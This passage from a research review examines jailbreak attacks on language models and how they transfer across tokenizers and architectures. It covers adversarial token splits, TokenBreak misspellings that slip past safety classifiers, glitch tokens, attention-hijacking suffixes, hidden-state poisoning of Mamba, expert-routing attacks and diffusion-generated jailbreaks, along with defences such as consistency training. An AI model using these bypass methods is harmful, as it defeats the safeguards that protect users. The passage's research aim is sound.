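The sensitive positions also move during later training. Wolf and colleagues repeated the measurement on chat models from three families and compared each with its base model. Olmo 3 kept only about 10% of its base model's pattern of sensitivity, while OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 kept 30–44%. A chat model uses its base model's tokenizer and starts from its weights, so much of what makes a particular cut disruptive must depend on the exact weights. However, these measurements cover harmless continuations, and the cuts that affect refusal could be more stable.

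Wolf and colleagues tested the attack on the chat version of OLMo-2-7B with 200 AdvBench requests. In canonical form, none of the requests drew an unsafe answer. AdvTok succeeded on 40.0% of them. Heavily fragmented random splits, made without any search, succeeded on 22.8% of attempts, so more than half of the effect came from fragmentation rather than the choice of cuts. Adding an adversarial split also raised the success rate of a jailbreak wrapper, a text that frames the request, from 12% to 68% of requests.

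Llama-Guard again judged the responses, which probably makes these rates too high. In a hand check, only 39 of 56 responses it had labeled unsafe were harmful answers to the request. The checked responses came from an earlier version of the experiment with a faulty chat template, so the exact error rate may not apply here. Geh and colleagues' much lower figure for OLMo 2, 10.8%, counts only the most harmful answers.

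Wolf and colleagues trained two probes to see what the attack changes inside the model. These are simple classifiers that read the activations at the end of the prompt. The refusal probe distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, and the topic probe assigns a harmful prompt to one of six topics. They trained both on prompts with canonical tokenization and applied them to other tokenizations of 63 new harmful prompts.

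| Split | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, as fragmented as the attack | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| AdvTok | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. Random fragmentation weakened both the refusal signal and the topic signal. The search weakened the refusal signal much further but left the topic signal about as strong as random fragmentation had. A jailbreak needs this combination because the model must still identify what the request is about to answer it.

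The part of the model that carries out refusals still worked. Wolf and colleagues took the 80 requests on which AdvTok had succeeded and added the refusal direction to the activations while the model answered. The model then refused 78.7% of them and gave unsafe answers to 5.0%. When they added a random vector of the same length instead, 92.5% of the answers were unsafe. The attack evidently keeps the refusal mechanism from starting. Adding the refusal direction is not a practical defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

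### Training a model to ignore the split

If refusal fails because safety training covered only one split, training on other splits should repair it. Wolf and colleagues call their version of this idea consistency training. A frozen copy of the model reads each prompt in its canonical split, while the copy in training reads the same prompt in several random splits and learns to behave like the frozen one. The method needs no example refusals, since the model's own behaviour is the target. The loss is

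L = [D(t₀) + D(t₁) + … + D(t_k)] / (k + 1),

where D(t) is the difference between the two copies when the one in training reads split t. The canonical split is t₀, and the others are the k random splits with the largest differences. Some versions compute D from the models' output probabilities and others from their activations.

The table shows how often AdvTok succeeded on OLMo-2-7B after different kinds of training. The search started over for each trained model, so memorizing a few dangerous splits would not have been enough to block the attack.

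| Training | AdvTok success |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, canonical splits only | 32.5% |
| Harmless prompts only, heavily split | 31.5% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, lightly split | 16.5% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts, heavily split | 2.0% |

Training on harmless prompts alone barely helped. It removed about three quarters of the distance between the final-layer activations for an oddly split harmful prompt and those for its canonical form, yet under attack the refusal probe was right only 33.3% of the time, almost the same as before training. The remaining quarter evidently contained what refusal depends on. Two representations can be close overall and still lead to different decisions about a harmful request. This matters for the theory that similar representations make attacks transfer, because a similarity score based on harmless prompts, like the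 one Angell and colleagues use, could miss such a difference between two models.

Wolf and colleagues also tested whether the training protects against adversarial suffixes. They used BEAST, an automated suffix search, on three models from 2024 and 2025. The table compares two objectives: matching the output probabilities over a whole answer, and matching the activations of every layer at the last position of the prompt.

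| Model | No training | Matching outputs | Matching last-position activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 46.5% | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.5% | 81.6% | 45.5% |

Matching last-position activations was the only objective that reduced the success of both AdvTok and BEAST on all three models. The improvement on Gemma is doubtful because 41% of the trained model's responses were degenerate, such as a single token repeated, and Wolf and colleagues counted these as safe. Unsafe responses made up 24.5% of all responses but about 42% of the coherent ones, which is not much better than the original 46.5%. The training also damaged the smaller models. Gemma's score on school-level maths problems fell from 74.5% to 20.4%, and Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 57.5% to 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%.

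Training to match outputs made Gemma and OLMo much less sensitive to how text is split, but easier to break with suffixes. Suffixes therefore can't work only through the weakness that AdvTok exploits. This is some evidence against the tokenizer explanation for suffixes, but the training used ordinary prompts, so the models may still be sensitive to how a nonsensical string is split. BEAST also searched for suffixes directly on each trained model, so the results don't show how well suffixes found on another model would have worked.

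### Why the attack needs access to tokens

Most services accept only text and split it canonically, so the model never receives the split that the attacker chose. SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025) makes the same point about security testers, who reach an application through web forms or an API and can't supply individual tokens.

The attack therefore threatens open-weight models, which anyone can run directly on chosen token numbers, and the few services that accept token numbers as input. The attack takes little skill on those services. Geh and colleagues' search needs the model's output probabilities, which many closed models hide, but Wolf and colleagues note that an attacker could instead try random splits, which often work.

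A service that accepts token numbers could protect itself by decoding every input to text and splitting it again. Geh and colleagues object that this can lose information, because some vocabularies contain different tokens that decode to the same string. They counted 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2. This is a problem for users who need a particular token, for example in fine-tuning, but splitting the text again still removes the attacker's split.

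Moving a split from one open model to another is also difficult. Every piece must exist in the target's vocabulary, which is likely for single characters but less so for longer fragments. Geh and colleagues came closest to a transfer test when they reused their splits on two safety classifiers, but each classifier had the same tokenizer as the model the splits came from. With splits from Llama 3, Llama-Guard missed 16.2% of AdvBench requests, up from 3.3% with the canonical splits. With splits from Gemma 2, ShieldGemma missed 63.3%, up from 53.3%.

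Some effect transferred from the chat models to the classifiers, but the specific splits may not have caused it. The test did not include random splits for comparison, and random splits produced more than half of the effect in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Each classifier is also a fine-tuned model related to the chat model whose splits it received, so the two share more than a tokenizer.

### Changing the text so that a key word breaks

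An attacker who can send only text can still influence how it is split by changing it. *The TokenBreak Attack* (Evans, Schulz and Yeung, 2025) describes a method, developed at the security company HiddenLayer, for getting a message past a classifier that screens for prompt injection, toxic language or spam. The attacker adds letters to certain words so that the classifier's tokenizer no longer produces the tokens the classifier has learned to recognize. The language model or person that receives the message still understands it.

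Whether adding a letter to the front of a familiar word works as an attack depends on how the tokenizer splits the result. For example, suppose *art* is a token and the attack changes it to *cart*. BPE applies its merges in the order it learned them. If it learned to join *c* and *a* before *a* and *r*, it may split *cart* into *ca*, *r* and *t*, so *art* no longer appears as a token. WordPiece, a related method, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary, starting from the left, so it may produce *car* and *t*.

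Unigram, a third method, gives every token a probability and chooses the split with the highest product. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.01 for *c*, 0.004 for *art*, 0.002 for *car* and 0.01 for *t*. Then

p(c) · p(art) = 0.00004 and p(car) · p(t) = 0.00002,

and Unigram keeps *art* whole. With other probabilities it would break the word too, so the method makes such breaks less likely but doesn't rule them out.

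Evans and colleagues tried the attack on many public classifiers and found that the tokenizer predicted the outcome.

| Classifier family | Tokenizer | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, DistilBERT | WordPiece | yes |
| RoBERTa | BPE | yes |
| DeBERTa-v2, DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram | no |

The explanation is plausible because the attack targets a specific step in tokenization. But every Unigram family in the table is a version of DeBERTa, which also differs from the others in its architecture and pretraining. Retraining one classifier with each of the three tokenizers would separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effects of these other differences.

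Evans and colleagues also tested three altered prompts on a classifier with a BPE tokenizer and on the language model behind it. The classifier caught all three originals and missed all three altered versions, while the language model responded to the original and altered versions in the same way. The researchers add that altered prompts can transfer between classifiers because most classifiers look for the same telltale tokens. A red team could therefore learn something useful about TokenBreak attacks on a closed classifier from an open one with the same type of tokenizer. Splitting the text again does not defend against TokenBreak, because the canonical split of the altered spelling is already the harmful one.

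Misspellings can also weaken a chat model's refusals. When Wolf and colleagues replaced a few random characters in harmful requests, OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers rose from zero to 19.5%, even though the tokenizer split the altered text canonically. Consistency training on harmful and harmless prompts kept the rate at or below 1.0%, although the training included no misspellings. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models interpret odd splits as typos. The training protected less well against Charmer, an attack that searches for the most damaging misspellings. Charmer succeeded on 50.0% of requests before training and on 41.6% after the output-matching version of the training.

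A tokenizer can also help detect altered text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter for requests disguised with ciphers or other encodings. A BPE tokenizer cuts such text into many short tokens because it has few merges for it, so the filter measures the average number of characters per token. For Llama 3, *Unbelievably* has twelve letters in three tokens, an average of 4, while *UNBELIEVABLY* takes six tokens and averages 2. The filter would therefore probably flag some harmless text written in capitals. It is also likely to miss a single letter added to a long message, which would hardly change the average.

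### Glitch tokens, random splits and bytes

HiddenLayer's *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* lists glitch tokens among the tokenizer features that attackers exploit. These tokens can arise because developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, sometimes from different text. A string that is common in the first text and rare in the second gets its own token, but that token hardly ever appears in training. Its vector stays close to its random starting value, and the model may behave erratically when given it. Unlike an adversarial split, a glitch token can often reach the model through ordinary text. An attack that relies on one should fail on a model whose tokenizer splits the same string into common pieces.

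Splitting text at random can also defend against attacks. In 2023 the *Baseline Defenses* paper tested this against adversarial suffixes using BPE-dropout, which skips some merges at random. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy tokenizer, *lowest* normally becomes *low* and *est*. If the merge of *lo* and *w* is skipped, it becomes *lo*, *w* and *est*. A suffix that depends on an exact sequence of tokens may then stop working, while ordinary words remain readable.

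In the later experiments, heavy random splitting made OLMo-2-7B answer harmful requests that it refused under canonical tokenization. A service that re-splits its inputs could therefore break some suffixes but weaken its own refusals. It would also lose accuracy, as Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks show. A light dropout rate reduces both problems but leaves more of the suffix intact. Consistency training might help, because the trained model keeps refusing under random splits. Zheng and colleagues mention a milder measure in DeepSeek-V3, whose developers randomly split some tokens made of several punctuation marks during training.

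A subword vocabulary allows up to 2^(n−1) splits of a string of n characters, because each gap between neighbouring characters can be a cut or not. In a byte-level model, every token is a single byte, so there is only one split and AdvTok has no alternatives to search. The Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues converted to use one token per byte should therefore be immune to adversarial splits. It could still be vulnerable to misspellings, because it has to recognize the altered word even though an added letter leaves the other tokens unchanged.

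Suffix attacks also remain possible, since an attacker can search over bytes as easily as over longer tokens. Byte-level models from different developers would still be useful for studying transfer, because they would all split every string the same way. Once the numbers the models assign to each byte were matched, GCG could add their gradients directly. If a suffix still failed to transfer, a difference in splitting could not be the reason.

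## Comparisons across attention designs and other architectures

Two models that split every string into the same tokens can still process them differently. A model's architecture is the fixed plan of its computations, as opposed to the numbers it learns in training. Most language models are transformers, which use attention to move information between positions. The table lists some variants and alternatives, and one way each could affect whether an attack transfers.

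| Design | What it changes | Possible effect on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention | Each position sees only a fixed number of the most recent ones | Text far from the end of the prompt may lose influence |
| Grouped-query attention | Several parallel attention units share part of their computation | A suffix may attract different units than in the source model |
| Position encoding | How the model represents order and distance | A suffix fitted to one distance from the answer may weaken at another |
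| Mixture of experts | A router sends each token to a few of many small networks | A suffix may depend on reaching particular networks |
| State-space model | A running memory of fixed size replaces attention | A suffix cannot attract attention but may overwrite the memory |
| Diffusion language model | The model fills in a masked answer in any order | An agreeable opening may no longer shape the rest of the answer |

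Hybrid models combine state-space layers with attention layers. To measure how any of these designs affects attack transfer, researchers need models that differ in architecture but share their training data. They have come closest to this with image classifiers.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while a vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) measured how attacks transfer among vision transformers and two groups of convolutional networks, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models. The BiT models had the same kind of pretraining on a large picture collection as the transformers.

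For each pair of models, the study took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, altered them with three attacks on the source model, and reported the highest success rate on the target. The table shows CIFAR-10 averages over two models from each group, excluding tests of a model on a copy of itself.

| Attacks found on | Vision transformers | BiT models | ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 83.7% | 43.9% | 13.9% |
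| BiT models | 12.7% | 63.7% | 8.3% |
| ResNets | 6.9% | 17.0% | 85.4% |

The formula used earlier for matching tokens also gives the benefit m of matching architectures. For vision transformers and BiT models,

m = ½[(83.7 − 43.9) + (63.7 − 12.7)] = 45.4 points.

Architecture probably explains much of this, since both groups had similar pretraining. But the same calculation gives 61.9 points for BiT models and ResNets, which are both convolutional but differ in pretraining and size, among other things. On ImageNet, a larger image dataset, the order is reversed, with about 37 points between transformers and BiT models and 28 between BiT models and ResNets. Differences in training can therefore reduce transfer about as much as a change of architecture.

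The ImageNet results also include a visual counterpart to a tokenizer mismatch. One version of a vision transformer takes images 224 pixels wide and splits them into 196 patches, while another takes images 512 pixels wide and splits them into 1,024. Attacks transferred from the 224-pixel version to the 512-pixel version 64.5% of the time, and 43.4% of the time in the other direction. Between two transformers of different depths that both take 224-pixel images, the rates were about 90%. Resizing the altered images may also have weakened the attacks, so the difference in patch count may not fully explain the lower rates.

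Two models can share weaknesses even when attacks rarely transfer between them. Mahmood and colleagues combined the gradients of a vision transformer and a BiT model to search for changes to a picture that fool both. They tested the attack on a defence that picks one of the two models at random for each picture, and it succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet. The two models' error rates therefore average about 91.8%, which means at least 83.6% of the pictures fooled both. Attacks on one model alone seldom found such changes.

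Later attacks have narrowed the gap in transfer from vision transformers to convolutional networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports that attacks found on a vision transformer fooled convolutional networks 83.8% of the time and other vision transformers 84.7%. Mahmood and colleagues saw their lowest transfer rates in the opposite direction, from convolutional networks to transformers.

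*Vision Transformers* (2025) tested whether adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns placed in a picture, transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers. The patches fooled the transformers between 40.0% and 99.97% of the time, depending on the model. The least and most vulnerable models have the same architecture and input patch size but were trained differently. The study did not test random patterns for comparison, so some of these errors may come from covering part of the picture.

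Transfer rates between models of the same type also depend on the type. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found transfer rates of 91.1–93.4% between vision transformers and 72–82.4% between convolutional networks.

State-space models for images share weaknesses with transformers too. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) tested Vision Mamba, which resembles a vision transformer with state-space blocks in place of attention. Among the transformers compared, Vision Mamba shared the most adversarial examples with DeiT, followed by the original ViT. DeiT and ViT have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in their training, so training may explain the difference.

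The 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues is still the best controlled comparison for text. It used one attack method on news articles. Attacks between LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, succeeded 44.8% of the time, and those between convolutional networks 44.2%. The rates across the two types were 35.3% and 34.3%. On average, attacks within a type succeeded more often by m = 9.7 points, about half of the 18.4 points for matching words or characters. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory, so it is distantly related to today's state-space models.

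### How suffixes capture attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif investigated why some GCG suffixes work on many requests and others on few. Each prompt consisted of a request, a suffix and the template tokens just before the answer. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 model, they blocked attention between different parts of the text. The attack almost always failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix, but only occasionally when other routes from the suffix were blocked.

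The researchers then copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed attacks on the same requests, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. A suffix therefore works mainly through the information that attention carries from it to these few positions.

To measure the effect, let Y be the vector that an attention layer adds at the last template position, and let Y_S be the part of Y that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

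D = (Y_S · Y) / |Y|².

For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), then Y is (4, 0) and D is 12/16, or 0.75. The dominance values of all parts of the prompt add up to 1.

In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had over 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreak instructions, and the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. The model may stop refusing because little information about the request reaches the positions where the answer begins.

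Dominance also partly predicts how many requests a suffix works on. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests jailbroken, accounting for about 30% of the variation in rank. The relationship remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only in attacks that the model refused, so it is not just a by-product of success. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5.

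Two interventions suggest that attention capture helps suffixes jailbreak models. Rewarding it during the search for suffixes raised the average share of requests that a suffix jailbroke from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen 2.5. Weakening the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens lowered the success rate on a set of GCG prompts from 60% to between 9% and 24%. This weakening lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by at most one point.

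These results concern one suffix used on many requests to the same model, not transfer to other models. Three model families are vulnerable to the same mechanism, but a particular suffix may dominate attention in only one of them, because dominance depends on each model's learned weights. Researchers could test this by checking whether a suffix's dominance in the target model predicts transfer better than its dominance in the source model.

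A sliding window probably offers little protection against a suffix, because the suffix sits right beside the template tokens and so stays inside the window. Gemma 2 already uses sliding windows in half of its layers. Grouped-query attention doesn't prevent capture either, since all three models in the study use it. Position encoding could matter more if the target's template puts a different number of tokens between the suffix and the answer. None of the studies described here varies any of these three choices alone, so their effect on transfer is still unknown.

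### State-space and hybrid models

A suffix can't capture attention in a model that has none, but it may be able to erase what came before it. Mamba, the best-known state-space design, reads tokens in order and keeps what it has read in a state h of fixed size:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t.

Here x_t is the current input, and A_t and B_t depend on it. A_t controls how much of the old state is kept. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) shows that some tokens make the old state shrink quickly. If each of L tokens leaves at most a fraction ρ of the state before it, at most ρ^L of the original remains after all L. With ρ = 0.5, six tokens leave less than 2%. Unlike Mamba, a transformer can still attend to the earlier text.

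Le Mercier and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size. Both models date from 2023, were trained on the same text, use the same tokenizer and have had no safety training. The pair is unusually well matched, but the test measured memory rather than jailbreaks. The models read a scientific abstract, a short trigger and six other abstracts, then answered true-or-false questions about the first abstract.

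Without a trigger, Mamba answered 61.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of seven handwritten triggers lowered its accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 points. Pythia showed no comparable drop, but its accuracy was already close to 50%, so it had little room to fall. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer from 2025, stayed almost perfectly accurate with every trigger. It is a more convincing example of resistance than Pythia but a worse match for Mamba, because it was trained on different data and further trained to follow instructions.

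One trigger found by automated search on Mamba reduced the scores of both Mamba and Pythia to the level of guessing. The two models share training data and a tokenizer, but this is weak evidence of transfer between architectures because Pythia's score was already low. The effect was much clearer on Jamba-1.7-Mini, a hybrid with 52 billion parameters, whose score fell from nearly perfect to the level of guessing. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted the same trigger. Le Mercier and colleagues suspect that the trigger does more than overwrite the state, because it contains a special end-of-text token.

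The handwritten triggers did not affect Jamba's memory, but similar text made prompt injection more effective on Jamba. Adding this text to injected instructions raised their success rate from 49.0% to 74.3% on Jamba and from 40.3% to 51.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it from 27.2% to 16.5% on Llama 3.3 70B. One part of the method, a fake completed answer, raised the rate on the 70B transformer by 12.6 points when used alone. Jamba and the Llama models also differ in data, tokenizer and safety training, so architecture may not fully explain these differences.

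*CLASP* (2026), which proposes a defence against these attacks, describes state-space models as having vulnerabilities that pure transformers do not share. Even if that is right, state-space models could still be vulnerable to jailbreaks found on transformers. A large m would be evidence that the architecture blocks transfer, but there appears to be no test that measures m for jailbreaks between state-space models and transformers.

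*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) may already provide a suitable pair of models. It presents a hybrid counterpart to the transformer Olmo 3 and compares the two after several stages of further training, including preference optimization. Its developers say they have not considered how the change of architecture affects safety.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which small networks, called experts, process each token. If refusals depend heavily on a few experts, an attacker can try to steer tokens away from them. *RouteHijack* (2026) describes such an attack, which succeeded on nearly 90% of requests to DeepSeek-MoE-16B and Qwen1.5-MoE, two 2024 models with many experts per layer.

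Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 16 experts per layer, was more resistant. The paper argues that with fewer experts, safety and general language ability overlap more, so avoiding the safety experts also damages the answer. Yet Mixtral has only eight experts per layer, and the attack succeeded on 75.1% of requests to it, compared with 14.6% without the attack. *RouteHijack* attributes this to weaker safety training, which makes the effect of the number of experts hard to isolate.

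This attack exploits a component that ordinary (dense) models lack, so its success doesn't show whether suffixes from dense models work on mixture-of-experts models. Some attacks do transfer between the two designs. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, suffixes from a dense Qwen model lengthened the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model. But the two models also differ in data and tokenizer, and there seems to be no controlled test of jailbreak transfer between dense and mixture-of-experts models.

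### Diffusion models as targets

A diffusion language model starts from a masked answer and fills it in over several passes, using the text on both sides of each gap. GCG aims for an agreeable opening, which strongly influences the rest of the answer when a model writes from left to right, but may have less influence when the model can fill in later words first.

Suffix searches on diffusion models have had limited success. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) reports a success rate of 16% on LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% on Llama 3 8B in earlier work, but the two models also differ in data, tokenizer and safety training. In *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026), the suffix attack mostly produced meaningless output, and the paper concludes that GCG's objective is poorly suited to diffusion models. A failed search doesn't show that the model would resist a good suffix found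 elsewhere.

*DiffuGuard* (2025) found adversarial suffixes on Llama 3 8B and applied them to diffusion models. This is a transfer test, so a low success rate could come from the change of model, from diffusion, or from both.

*Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (Gan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests four diffusion models with several jailbreaks designed for left-to-right models. The table shows HarmBench success rates for GCG, AutoDAN and the paper's own method.

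| Target model | No attack | GCG | AutoDAN | Masked harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 17.7% | 24.3% | 11.5% | 76.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 76.5% |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.0% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 76.5% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 29.0% | 38.5% | 0.8% | 61.3% |

GCG added only 6.6 to 11.6 points, and AutoDAN reduced harmful answers on three of the four models. Gan and colleagues conclude that such jailbreaks do not transfer effectively to diffusion models. But the comparison doesn't include a left-to-right target model with the same data, tokenizer and safety training, so it can't separate the effect of diffusion from the effects of other differences.

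AutoDAN's results also depend heavily on the setup. *MaskForge* (2026) reports success rates of 74.5% on LLaDA-Instruct and 46.5% on Dream-Instruct, compared with 11.5% and 6.5% in the table. Because the rates differ so much for the same attack and models, neither set reliably measures how diffusion affects transfer.

The last column of the table describes a different kind of attack. Gan and colleagues first jailbreak a left-to-right model, then mask most of its harmful answer and have the diffusion model fill in the gaps. They transfer part of the answer between the models, not the input that overcame the first model's refusal. The method exploits a separate weakness of diffusion models, their ability to complete text around fixed words.

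### Diffusion models as sources

A diffusion model can also run this process in reverse and fill in a prompt that fits a given answer. Lüdke and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, used this ability to generate jailbreaks with LLaDA-MoE, without access to the target models. They counted a request as broken if any of 2,000 generated prompts worked. If each prompt has a probability α of success, the chance that at least one of N works is

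1 − (1 − α)^N.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (α = 0.1%), at least one of 2,000 attempts succeeds about 86% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeds about 10% of the time. The generated prompts got three ordinary chat models to comply with every request, but so did 2,000 random changes to each request's characters. The results on three versions of Llama 3 8B trained further to resist attacks are more informative.

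| Method | Latent adversarial training | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes found on Llama 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Random character changes | 6% | 77% | 2% |
| Paraphrases by an uncensored Llama 3 | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| Prompts from LLaDA-MoE | 98% | 100% | 88% |

With 100 attempts per request, prompts from the diffusion model LLaDA-MoE succeeded on 53% of requests to GPT-5, compared with 13% for random changes and 4% for GCG suffixes from Llama 3 8B. Attacks can therefore transfer from a diffusion model to transformers that generate text from left to right, despite the difference in architecture.

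It is less clear that diffusion itself makes the prompts transfer so well. The paraphrases are the closest comparison, since they also came from a language model and had 2,000 attempts. But the Llama model that wrote them had to keep the meaning of the request, while LLaDA-MoE started from a harmful answer and could generate any prompt that fitted it. LLaDA-MoE was also a base model without safety training, and its data and tokenizer differed from Llama's. The prompts read like ordinary text, which may help them work across tokenizers. Lüdke and colleagues had to exclude special tokens because the model otherwise inserted its own template markers, producing jailbreaks that did not transfer.

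They attribute the transfer to shared training data. If the source and the target both approximate the same distribution of text, a prompt that often precedes a harmful answer in that distribution should draw one from either model. Their formal guarantee is that the chance of success is at least

1 − (1 − (q − ε))^N,

where q is the share of sufficiently effective prompts among those that go with the answer in the common distribution, and ε is the source model's distance from that distribution. The guarantee applies only if q is at least ε. If effective prompts make up 0.1% of the total, ε must be below 0.1% for the bound to promise anything, and two real language models are unlikely to match a common distribution that closely. The argument suggests why transfer can happen but doesn't predict how often.

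As evidence for the role of data, Lüdke and colleagues compare three diffusion models as sources.

| Source model | Training tokens | Latent adversarial training | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Success rises with the amount of training, but nearly all of the increase is between Dream and LLaDA. Dream began as a left-to-right model, and its token count leaves out that earlier training, so it may have been trained on far more text than the table shows. Lüdke and colleagues suggest that starting this way made Dream worse at generating a prompt from an answer. LLaDA-MoE was trained on almost nine times as much text as LLaDA, but its success rate is only two to eight points higher, and the two models also differ in architecture.

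## Measurements of shared representations and the distillation experiment

Lüdke and colleagues inferred the role of shared data from three diffusion models that differed in several ways. Angell and colleagues tested the rival explanation, shared representations, more directly. They measured how similar the representations of 20 models were and compared that similarity with how well attacks transferred between the models. Then they trained some of the models to be more alike and checked whether transfer increased.

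### Scoring two million responses

The 20 models, all from 2024, include seven Llama 3, seven Gemma and six Qwen 2.5 models, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 adversarial inputs. Each model responded to each input ten times, so the judge scored about two million responses. An input's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest. For example, an input that draws nine refusals and one answer with a score of 0.8 has a strength of 0.08 and a success of 0.8. The study uses strength for the source model and success for the target, because an attacker needs only one harmful answer from the target.

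Repeated sampling mattered because scores for the same input often varied widely. For about a quarter of the inputs, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by at least 0.75, and for nearly a fifth, one response scored 0 and another scored 1. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that even ten responses are far too few to catch rare failures. If a model answers harmfully once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer.

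*Source* has a looser meaning here than in the suffix experiments. The 33 strategies came from an existing benchmark, and nobody had searched for these attacks on the 20 models. Any model can therefore be the source for any other, and the study tests whether an attack that is strong on one model also succeeds on the other.

### Measuring similarity by neighbours

To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded each model's activations at the last position of the prompt, 80% of the way through its layers. For every instruction they then listed the 100 others whose vectors lay closest to it. The mutual nearest-neighbour similarity of the two models is

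number of neighbour links found in both models / number found in at least one.

Here is a small case with four prompts and one neighbour for each.

| Prompt | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about rain | Poem about snow | Cake recipe |
| Poem about snow | Poem about rain | Poem about rain |

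The models share three links but give the rain poem different neighbours. That makes five different links in total, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

The score is lower than the share of neighbours the models have in common. If two models share a fraction s of each prompt's neighbours, the score is s/(2 − s). A score of 0.5, which few pairs in the study exceeded, means they share about 67 of every 100 neighbours. Two unrelated arrangements would share about one in 100 and score 0.005.

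The measure comes from research on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the hypothesis is that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, even if their architectures, training data or types of input differ. If the hypothesis is right, jailbreaks that exploit this shared representation might transfer between models with little training data in common.

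Some of the evidence for convergence came from flawed measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after scrambling how inputs were paired between the two models. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in the distances between those inputs.

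This favours the measure that Angell and colleagues chose. It also casts further doubt on the high CKA scores that Gupta and colleagues found between independent models, because CKA is among the measures whose trend with model size largely disappeared after correction. Angell said in the talk that which of the two measures they used made little difference in principle, and that the team had mainly experimented with which layer to use. They chose the 80% point because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would if they had chosen the layer in advance.

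### Similarity and transfer across 380 pairs

Angell and colleagues measured transfer with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one attack is picked at random from those that succeeded on the target and another from those that failed on it, the AUROC is the probability that the successful one was stronger on the source. An attack counted as successful if its best score on the target was at least 0.5.

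Suppose two attacks with source strengths of 0.9 and 0.4 succeed on the target, and two with strengths of 0.6 and 0.1 fail. In three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, the success had the higher source strength, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means source strength predicts success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means every success had a higher source strength than every failure.

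The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, but Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions, which leaves 190 distinct values. No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, but some pairs with low similarity had strong transfer. Among the six models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relationship was tighter and roughly linear, though these models form only 15 pairs.

The AUROC can be high even when few attacks transfer. If only ten of the 10,329 inputs worked on a target, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. It can also be high for reasons unrelated to shared flaws. Some of the benchmark's strategies disguise the request with a cipher, and an attack that uses a cipher neither model can read will fail on both. Such failures raise the AUROC for similar and dissimilar pairs alike, which may be one reason why some dissimilar pairs had such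 high values.

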